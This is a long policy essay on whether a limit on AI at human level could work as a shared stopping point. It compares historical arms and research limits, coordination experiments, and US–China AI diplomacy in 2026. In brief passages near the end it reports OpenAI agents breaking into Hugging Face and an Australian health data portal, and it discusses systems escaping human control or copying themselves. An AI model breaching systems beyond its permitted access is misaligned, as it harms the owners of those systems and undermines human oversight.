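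The naval treaties ended because Japan left, not because of cheating. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of American battleship strength and settled for 60. In 1934 it demanded equality, and when the others refused, it gave notice that it would leave. Equality was a natural stopping place between Britain and the United States, and neither seriously challenged it for battleships. Japanese naval officers had resented the 60 per cent ratio, which was not a natural stopping place, from the start. But Japan had also invaded Manchuria in 1931 and wanted to dominate East Asia, so a better-chosen ratio might not have kept it in the treaties.

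The naval limits still prevented a battleship race among the leading navies for about fifteen years, and those navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. Limits of degree can last for a while between rivals who negotiate them in detail and would rather not pay for an arms race.

### Fourteen days

In biology, the best-known line drawn across a continuous process is the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. An American ethics board proposed it in 1979, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

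Warnock's committee accepted that there was no single biological stage at which research had to stop, but it thought the public needed a definite limit. At around 14 or 15 days, a faint band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body. Until about then an embryo can split into twins, so some people see the streak as the start of an individual. The committee could have chosen another landmark. The end of implantation in the womb comes slightly earlier, and Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form.

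British law requires researchers to stop growing a human embryo when the primitive streak appears, and it treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 whether or not anyone has checked. Anybody can count the days, even when biologists disagree about whether a particular embryo has a streak. The 14-day limit also spread easily to other countries, and more than a dozen adopted it in laws or guidelines, including China in 2003.

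The 14-day rule for human embryo research was easy to keep because for decades no one could keep an embryo alive outside the body for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its limit only five years later, in May 2021. It removed longer cultures from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion and case-by-case review, without setting a new limit.

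The legal limits have been more durable. Britain's regulator backed an extension to 28 days in 2024, but changing the law requires a vote in Parliament. Meanwhile, scientists have found a way around the definition by assembling stem cells into structures that resemble embryos. This involves no fertilisation, so there is no first day from which to count.

The embryo researchers faced a national regulator and could be prosecuted for breaking the rule. They wanted discoveries and publications, while rivals in AI may see national survival at stake. If a limit came under pressure this quickly among regulated scientists, a limit between AI rivals could come under pressure sooner. A limit on superintelligence would look secure until someone was able to break it, as the embryo rule did until 2016.

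### How a thing works and what it does

A break in effect is a gap in what things do, such as the gap in power between the Hiroshima bomb and every earlier bomb. A break in mechanism is a gap in how they work. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons lost its break in effect around 1960 but kept its break in mechanism. An explosion equal to 15 tons of TNT could come from either kind of weapon, but only a nuclear weapon uses a nuclear reaction, and radioactive debris can show whether one took place.

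| Line | Gap in effect? | Yes-or-no fact behind it | What it limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gas | Partial, since tear gas rarely kills | Whether the weapon poisons or irritates the body, with some doubtful cases | Use in war |
| No nuclear weapons | Not since small warheads | Whether a nuclear reaction drives the explosion | Use in war |
| Naval tonnage | No | None | What navies may own |
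| 14 days | No | Whether the primitive streak has appeared, or the day has passed | A research practice |
| No AI beyond human level | None seen so far | None agreed | What developers may build |

A yes-or-no distinction isn't enough by itself, because governments may draw their line somewhere else. Submarines work differently from other ships, so a ban on them would have had a clear boundary, and Britain proposed one at the Washington conference. The others refused, and governments later agreed that submarines could sink merchant ships only after getting the crews and passengers to safety. This rule, which limited the use of submarines but still allowed them, collapsed at the start of the Second World War. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain declared war, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on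 Pearl Harbor.

"Beyond human level" describes an effect, namely that a system can do more than people can. No known process starts inside the machine when it passes that level. Systems just above and just below the line may have the same design and training data. OpenAI tripled a model's score on a puzzle test by changing two settings, which is more like adding naval tonnage than starting a nuclear chain reaction.

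Rivals could tie the limit to a fact about how AI systems work. Conjecture's proposal to build AI from inspectable, human-sized steps is one candidate. Or they could follow Warnock by choosing a visible event in the continuous process and setting a number that marks when it has been reached. The event would have to happen well before the danger, and developers would have to be unable to skip it in the way that embryo models skip fertilisation.

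Even a good marker of human-level AI would lack the history that strengthened the lines against gas and nuclear weapons. Governments banned gas after it had injured or killed about a million soldiers, and the nuclear taboo grew out of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In both cases people had seen what they were agreeing never to do again. The people who most fear superintelligence think nobody would be able to learn from its first use.

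### Limits on use and limits on existence

The lines against using gas and nuclear weapons let countries keep the weapons, which made it easier for rivals to hold back because they could still retaliate. If Germany had used gas in 1944, Britain could have replied within days from existing stocks. A cap on AI would forbid even building superintelligence. A government that discovered its rival had secretly built it could threaten to build its own, but it might be too late, and if the argument for the cap is right, a second system would increase the danger to everyone.

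Rivals can also see when a limit on using nuclear weapons holds, because everyone knows when a war has ended without a nuclear explosion. But a laboratory that decides not to train a more capable model may leave no visible trace, so a rival can't tell restraint from delay or successful concealment.

Limits on what may exist have a mixed record. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their possession without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention does provide for inspections, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

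The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has done better than many people expected. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence*, Schelling counted nine countries with nuclear weapons, possibly soon ten. When he wrote the book, serious estimates of the likely number were three or four times higher. But under the treaty a country can still come close to the line without crossing it. From 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025, although nobody had shown that it had built a bomb.

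Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty account for enriched uranium and plutonium by the kilogram, rather than estimating how destructive a country's bombs would be. Their benchmark for the amount that might make one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The nearest equivalents for AI are advanced chips and the computation they perform. Inspectors can count both, but they can't tell from either whether a system has passed human level.

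## What experiments show about focal points and uncertain thresholds

The rules on poison gas and on bombing cities differed in clarity, but the weapons also differed in usefulness, so it's hard to tell from history which difference mattered. In a laboratory, experimenters can change only the payoffs or what the players know and keep the rest of the game the same. Some have studied whether people still choose an obvious option when it suits one side better, and others whether groups stop short of a danger when they don't know where it is.

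### Matching on a label

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran a more careful version of the puzzles that Schelling had tried on his acquaintances. They asked one group to answer open questions, such as naming a flower, however they liked, and asked another group to try to give the same answer as an unseen partner. The second group matched far more often. If people had just given the first answer that came to mind, both groups would have matched equally often. Someone who likes lilies may say "rose" when she needs to match, because she expects her partner to say it.

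People can also learn a focal point. In *The emergence of salience*, Alberti, Hargreaves Heap and Sugden had people play a series of similar but not identical coordination games. At first the players matched no more often than chance. They gradually became about as successful as people who have an obvious focal point, apparently by choosing options that resembled earlier successes. Rivals in AI might build a shared limit in the same way, through smaller agreements, but only if their early failures are mild enough to survive.

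### When the obvious option suits one side

In these games the players didn't care which option they matched on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports an experiment that gave some players a reason to care. Players chose between Chicago's famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When a match on either building paid both players $100, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. When a match paid one player $100 and the other $101, and the building determined who got the extra dollar, only about 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower.

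The extra dollar hardly changes what a player should do. A player who would get $100 at the Sears Tower and $101 across the street should still choose the Sears Tower if she thinks the other player is even 51 per cent likely to go there. But she now has to guess whether the other player will follow the label, hold out for the extra dollar or give way, and the other player has to guess the same about her.

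The skyscraper game was unpaid. Its instructions, which Crawford and colleagues published in a web appendix, asked people to imagine that they were playing. The researchers also ran a paid game with the labels X and Y, in which people preferred X when the payoffs were equal. But when a match paid one player $5 and the other $6, most people in each role chose the option that paid them more.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested whether larger sums would make people concentrate on matching. Each of 288 students at the University of East Anglia played once, choosing between A and B. The table shows how often two players drawn at random would match; tossing coins would give 50 per cent.

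| Game | Equal payoffs | Unequal payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skyscrapers, imaginary $100 or $101 | 82% | About 52% |
| X or Y, $5 or $6 | 64% | 46% |
| A or B, £0.50 or £0.60 | 75% | 50% |
| A or B, £5 or £6 | 72% | 50% |
| A or B, £15 or £18 | 96% | 50% |

Higher stakes helped the students only when the payoffs were equal. With unequal payoffs, they did no better for £15 than for 50 pence. Schelling's heads-or-tails game also had unequal payoffs. About seven in ten respondents chose heads in each role, so two of them drawn at random would have matched only 58 per cent of the time.

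Nearly any limit on AI would benefit the leader and the follower differently. Suppose they are considering two limits, the level of today's best system and a well-known test of human level that no system has passed. The leader would rather stop now, while it is ahead, but the follower would rather stop after it has caught up. Even if the human-level test is much better known, the follower can't be sure the leader will settle for it.

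Later bargaining experiments are less discouraging. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) consider it "too extreme" to conclude that labels only help people choose between options that pay the same. In their experiment, 69 per cent of players chose an option that paid both sides equally. Other experimenters found that players matched more often when the payoffs emphasised their common interest, although the conflict between them still reduced matching somewhat.

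Rivals in AI could also have two advantages that players in the label games lacked. The players couldn't talk, whereas governments can negotiate over who gives way and what they get in return. Each player could also hope to match on another option that paid more, but if human level were the only limit anyone had heard of, a government that disliked it would have to compare it with no limit at all.

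### Ten people and a known cliff

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, with instructions that didn't mention the climate. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for 10 cents each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

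Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither was binding. Each version of the game had ten groups:

- When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight groups bought enough. In each of the other two, one person bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged.
- When they knew the group needed 150 chips but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups bought enough.
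- When the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, the groups bought an average of 77. Only one group bought enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, a 7 per cent chance, and it was unlucky.
- When both the number and the loss were uncertain, the average was 80. Three groups had a chance of between 9 and 20 per cent, and all three were unlucky.

The students who didn't know the threshold pledged an average of 15.8 chips each, slightly more than the 14.7 pledged by those who did, but then bought fewer than eight. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, whereas 82 per cent of the others bought fewer than they had pledged.

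The payoffs explain most of this. Suppose a student knows that the group needs 150 chips and expects the other nine to buy 15 each. She can buy her 15 for €6, or buy none and lose €15. Everybody else faces the same choice, so she has good reason to trust them to buy their share. This is a coordination game, and 15 chips each is the obvious focal point. In a separate theoretical paper, Barrett wrote that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

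Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the other nine buy 20 chips each to be safe. The student's twentieth chip costs €1. It pays her 5 cents and reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to her. The chip is worth €2 to the group, but she gets only 20 cents of that, so she would rather let somebody else buy it. The others have the same incentive, so the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma.

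### How much uncertainty cooperation survived

The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the buyer. An expensive chip costs her 95 cents after the 5 cents she gets back. Buying it makes sense only if *w* is less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

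Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges, all centred on 150. They report 500 students in 50 groups, though the results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 results and may come from the same sessions.

| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
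| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The groups coped fairly well when the threshold might be 3 per cent higher or lower than expected, but not when it might be off by 7 per cent. Nobody can estimate anywhere near that precisely how capable AI must be to become dangerous.

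The limit of 15.8 chips depends on the payoffs. If the loss had been €150 instead of €15, the tolerable range would have been about 158 chips, and buying 20 chips each would have been an equilibrium even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone faces an enormous loss, so it might hold back despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. But a government that thinks the chance of any danger is only one in ten would treat a loss of €150 like one of €15. The students knew that they would lose at least €10, whereas people in the AI debate disagree about whether there will be a catastrophe at all. A larger reward for pressing on also makes restraint harder. For example, doubling the price of an expensive chip would cut the tolerable range by about half.

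*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, though often not enough to avoid disaster.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

People who debate limiting AI to human level tend to conflate uncertainty about where human level lies with uncertainty about where AI becomes dangerous. Where human level lies depends on which humans, tasks and tests people choose, but no agreement can settle where AI becomes dangerous.

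Suppose two governments agree to build nothing that scores above 80 on a joint test. Both know the limit, and a panel publishes every score, but neither knows at what score people would lose control of a system. It could be 60, 90 or 300. A government considering a system that scores 82 would know that it breaks the agreement, but may well judge that two more points add very little danger. It would get most of the benefit from those points, while the whole world would share the risk.

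In the game with a known threshold, the line and the danger were in the same place. If a group stopped at 149 chips, everybody lost €15 without anyone having to impose a penalty. By contrast, nothing would necessarily happen at a score of 80.

In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, climate negotiators recognised a clear limit of 2 °C of warming, although the temperature at which the climate becomes dangerous remained uncertain. Three years later, Barrett and Dannenberg observed that the cuts countries had pledged virtually guaranteed they would exceed the limit. That probably had a lot to do with cost and domestic politics as well as the uncertain threshold.

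The MIRI draft sets its cap far below today's frontier because the danger point is unknown. The equivalent in the game is for everyone to buy 20 chips, which is best for the group but which the groups failed to do. A margin protects everyone only if each party refrains from using part of it.

A clear line can help indirectly, because it gives the parties something to enforce. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a student who skips an expensive chip when the others buy 20 each gains 80 cents. A fine of more than 80 cents for each chip below 20 would remove that incentive, even if the group didn't know the true threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Countries then wanted to join as long as others did. For AI, the penalty might be losing access to advanced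 computer chips, or the end of the other side's restraint. Either penalty would require the parties to agree that somebody had crossed the line, so a vague definition of human level would weaken it.

### Students and states

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that students playing with €11 are very unlike governments. Governments have advisers and months to negotiate, and they have to answer to voters, generals or a party. They also deal with each other repeatedly, whereas the students in the threshold games bought chips only once, so nobody could respond to a breach. Retaliation might have kept some of those groups cooperating.

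The experiments are better evidence about incentives than about amounts. Barrett and Dannenberg calculated the tolerable range from the payoffs, and behaviour changed about where they predicted. A government facing similar incentives would have a similar reason to cheat, but the figures of 3 and 7 per cent are specific to the chip game. The number of players seems to matter less than one might expect. Two players with the same costs and losses as the ten students would have the same tolerable range, because each would still compare the price of one more chip with their own loss.

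The evidence on labels is harder to apply to AI rivals. It comes from strangers who chose once, without communicating, between options such as X and Y. That is close to Schelling's tacit bargaining but very different from negotiating at a summit. Isoni and colleagues read Schelling as saying that such games could be simplified models of real bargaining, even when the parties can communicate. Still, the results are probably a better guide to whether rivals would stop at the same place without an agreement than to whether they could negotiate one.

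### A race with a clear line

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race directly by recruiting people online, matching them in pairs and analysing the choices of 338 players. Each player played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, which the players split if they tied.

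A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their rivals. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds that the player would now choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

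The finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates don't show that one round's choice caused the next. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, funded Han's work.

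The players could have held to a clear line, which was never to choose Unsafe. The line was all-or-none, and each player could see at once if the other had crossed it. Players still often chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

The prize helps to explain why, because it made a small breach very profitable unless the rival responded. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one player chose Unsafe just once and the other never responded, the first would win by half a step. Even in the riskiest version, the chance of a setback would be only 10 per cent, so the first player's average payoff would be about 99 units.

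Real AI developers may have more reason to hold back than these players did. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the pair faced no shared catastrophe. The players also could not commit to a limit before the race began. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring and a coordinated slowdown next.

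## Whether Washington, Beijing and the AI companies see the same line

Both players in the laboratory games saw the same labels, but the American and Chinese governments no longer use the same word for AI. Each side has to judge which limits the other would recognise, mostly from what the other says and does in public. Governments and companies provided plenty of this evidence between September and the end of November 2026.

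### One word with two meanings

On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage super intelligence." According to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, he renamed AI in US government documents because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

Trump was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, and he was promising to support it. Anyone who knew the word from the campaign to prohibit superintelligence could have heard a promise to build what the campaigners oppose. China's state news agency understood him in the general sense. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports him as saying that the United States will only encourage artificial intelligence.

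The two meanings lead to very different readings of the same phrases:

| Phrase | If it means AI far beyond humans | If it means AI in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Ban superintelligence" | Stop before AI far surpasses people | Stop all AI |
| "We will only encourage super intelligence" | Race past human level | Support the AI industry |
| A channel for "SI incidents" | No use until superintelligence exists | Covers AI agents that break into websites today |
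| "SI" must not be autonomous in major military actions | Restricts few present systems, if any | Restricts every military AI system |

The last two phrases come from recent US–China arrangements, where American officials clearly intend the broad meaning, which is also more useful there. But the broad meaning makes the first phrase sound like a call to stop all AI, which no major government would agree to, so campaigners now have to correct that misunderstanding before they can make their case.

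A single article can use both meanings of "superintelligence". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, uses "SI" for AI in general. It also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter" than humans, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". The article doesn't explain that Wang and Ansari mean something narrower than AI in general.

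Translation adds to the problem. Chinese has separate standard terms for artificial intelligence (*rengong zhineng*) and superintelligence (*chaoji zhineng*). A faithful translation of the new American wording will seem to be about machines smarter than people.

Schelling noted that a party that dislikes the obvious outcome can obscure it by introducing more definitions. The renaming has that effect, though Trump's stated reason for it sounds more like marketing. People can still say "smarter than any human", as Bernie Sanders does, and a treaty can define its terms. The confusion matters most in slogans and opinion polls, where people can't ask what a word means.

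The two American polls that found 64 and 69 per cent support for restrictions asked about superintelligence. A respondent who has picked up Trump's use of the word might now think the question is about banning ChatGPT. Both polls also attached conditions to the ban, so they may be a better measure of support for waiting until AI is safe than of support for stopping at a particular level. A British YouGov poll, reported by Time magazine in February 2025, asked instead about "smarter-than-human" AI, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing its development.

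### What Beijing hears from Washington

The day before his UN speech, Trump wrote on social media, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). On the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

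The two governments, however, had just held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

Trump's later remarks are just as mixed. In November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but he also said "we have to watch it", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He called AI "almost completely good". A day later he said that the United States and China could set up safeguards together, and that "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported both remarks in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

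These statements are consistent if Trump wants safeguards on how people use AI but no limit on how capable it becomes, which would rule out a cap at human level. He talks as if he is confident enough of controlling superintelligence that he would build it even if China stopped.

Politicians exaggerate, as President Eisenhower did about using nuclear weapons. But Beijing can't know what Trump is thinking, and American chip policy gives it more evidence than his speeches do.

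On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

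Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. If Chinese officials agree with him, they will see an American proposal to stop at human level as a proposal to stop while America is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees the same difficulty from the American side. In a discussion that VOA reported, he said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

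### The bills in Washington and London

A US law against superintelligence would give Beijing better evidence of American intentions than a speech could, but none is likely soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and both the Sanders–Casar bill and Josh Hawley's S. 2938 will lapse if they haven't passed by then, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, which may help Sanders, but Trump could veto a ban, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Ansari wrote in late November that action on AI "can't wait until 2027", but it almost certainly won't come before then.

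The British government has refused to support the bill. Ministers control most of the timetable in the House of Commons, so a backbench MP's bill rarely becomes law without their help. Even if it passed, the ban would not bind the United States or China, though it would apply to Google DeepMind's work in London and give other countries a text to copy.

Leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI in September, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. The United States and China did not sign. Countries without frontier developers can make a limit better known, but the rivals would still have to keep it themselves.

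### Beijing's reading

China's Foreign Ministry has rejected calls to slow AI development. It has been more diplomatic about Trump's new name for the technology.

The White House said in September that the United States and China had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government's account doesn't use the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

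Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's Foreign Ministry politely declined to adopt it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus.

The mismatch does little harm as long as everyone knows that the two names refer to the same meetings. It would matter much more in a treaty that set a limit. If the American text capped "super intelligence" and the Chinese text capped "artificial intelligence", each government could cite its own text to support a different rule.

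Xi also said in July that no single country should dominate AI. A freeze at today's capabilities would preserve the American lead that he objects to, so he would probably want China to catch up first. A limit at human level would let China catch up only if American systems were still below that level, or if the United States gave up any that were above it.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, doubts that any single threshold can separate safe AI from unsafe AI. He instead proposes graded responses that become stronger as the risk rises.

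The OpenAI agents that broke into another company are good evidence for his premise. Restrictions that tighten in steps also make mistakes less serious. Suppose inspections go from yearly to monthly at a test score of 60, and further development stops at 90. If two governments disagree about whether a system scored 59 or 61, only eleven extra inspections a year are at stake. With a single cap at 60, the same disagreement would decide whether the system may exist, and one false alarm could end the agreement.

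But every step needs its own threshold, and rivals have to see each one the same way. Graded responses are a "some gas" rule, which suits governments that already share a test and an inspection body. Liu's proposal could be combined with a cap if the last step were absolute, as in Anthony Aguirre's scheme, but the two governments would still have to agree on where to put that step.

Liu is one analyst, and the Chinese government may not share his view. But if a specialist in Beijing rejects the idea of a single threshold, American officials can't assume that their Chinese counterparts would first think of stopping at human level.

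### What the dialogue has produced

Bessent described the American aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, to keep human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

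None of this limits capability, but the exchange on testing could help with a limit later. GPT-6 Astra's score on a set of puzzle games depended heavily on the software that connected it to the test. If the two governments had already compared their methods, they would at least know whether they were disagreeing about the software or the model.

The incident channel needs its own threshold, because the governments have to decide which incidents to report. The experts VOA interviewed in the autumn suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

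The summer's incidents show how much these tests differ. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, the breach met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Another OpenAI agent's breach of a health data portal in Australia would meet neither on a strict reading, because Australia is not one of the two countries and the breach seems not to have shut anything down.

This is a good problem for rivals to practise on because a disagreement about whether to make a telephone call is far less dangerous than one about whether a rival has built superintelligence. A few years of agreed notifications might also give the two governments some successes to build on, as players had in the experiment by Alberti and colleagues. As Triolo pointed out, both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report incidents.

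Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His wording varied within the interview. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which covers every such decision. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, which leaves out minor operations and depends on what counts as major.

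The Chinese account was different again. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence doesn't mention the military. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence in 1985, and leaders have since been able to repeat it without negotiating a new one. The understanding on military AI has no such sentence yet. Its closest precedent is a narrower agreement, reached by Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

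Schelling pointed out that an unwritten convention can last, so this one could too. But "major" is less clear than "no nuclear weapons", and without a text people can honestly remember its meaning in different ways.

### What the companies say they are building

American executives have said more about slowing down than either government has. After Dario Amodei called for pacing in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

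Slowing down does not set a stopping point, and two executives who both want to go slower may both expect to build superintelligence eventually. Several companies, in China as well as the United States, have said they intend to. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Later that year, Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

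The companies distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence, but they treat the two as successive stages of their work. A rival who reads their plans therefore has good reason to expect them to continue past human level.

Wang's essay *Superintelligence is Arriving*, published on 22 November, is unusual because it comes from inside a company whose laboratory has "superintelligence" in its name. He finds it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and he urges researchers to leave the "default path". But a thousand times is far beyond human level, so someone could share his fear and still see no reason to stop at a system two or even ten times as capable as people.

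### If the line is already behind one of them

If Astra counts as AGI, as OpenAI's Greg Brockman has suggested it may, at least one company has reached human level, and a rule against exceeding that level would apply immediately. If a rival government thinks Brockman is wrong, it will expect everyone to be able to advance further before reaching the limit.

Brockman's remark is hard to use as evidence because of his incentives. A company that sells AI gains from calling it human-level, but would gain from denying this to an inspector who could order the company to stop.

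If the United States and China nevertheless agreed that Astra had crossed the line, they could require OpenAI to withdraw it. Withdrawal would be hard to verify, because a company can keep a copy of a model on a few hard drives. When navies scrapped battleships after the Washington conference of 1921–22, rivals could watch the ships being broken up. The two governments could instead exempt Astra and forbid any more capable model, but that would be the same as the stop-now rule and would raise the same dispute between leader and follower.

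They could also raise the limit from human level to some point above it, as OpenAI proposes. But human ability is something of a landmark, and twice human ability is not. Rivals who had already given up one limit would also have reason to expect the next one to move.

A limit on behaviour would avoid the question, because two governments can disagree about whether Astra is as intelligent as a person and still agree that it must not launch an attack or copy itself onto somebody else's computers.

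### "Human control" as the shared phrase

The best evidence that a common vocabulary is forming is that parties who agree on very little else about AI all say humans should stay in control of it. Xi said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control". Bessent wants to keep "human judgment firmly in command". The 20 or more countries that called for safeguards in September want advanced AI to remain under human direction and oversight, and OpenAI titled its proposal *People must remain in control of the future*.

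"Human control" meets some of Schelling's conditions well. It is short, keeps its meaning in translation, and seems to have more supporters on both sides than any other phrase. It also sounds all-or-none, but in practice control comes in degrees. A person may approve every action a system takes, watch and step in occasionally, or only be able to switch it off. A commander with ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision, but perhaps not enough to reassure anybody. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

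The phrase also permits a developer to build anything it believes it can control. Washington and Beijing could sincerely repeat it while racing past human level, if each trusted its own engineers to keep control. It implies a cap at human level only to someone who already accepts that people can't supervise a system smarter than themselves, and Trump and Bessent have given no sign that they accept this.

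Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could write the military understanding as a single sentence, in English and Chinese, that settles whether it covers "any" decision or only "major" ones. That would still be a limit on use, but each government would know what the other had agreed to.
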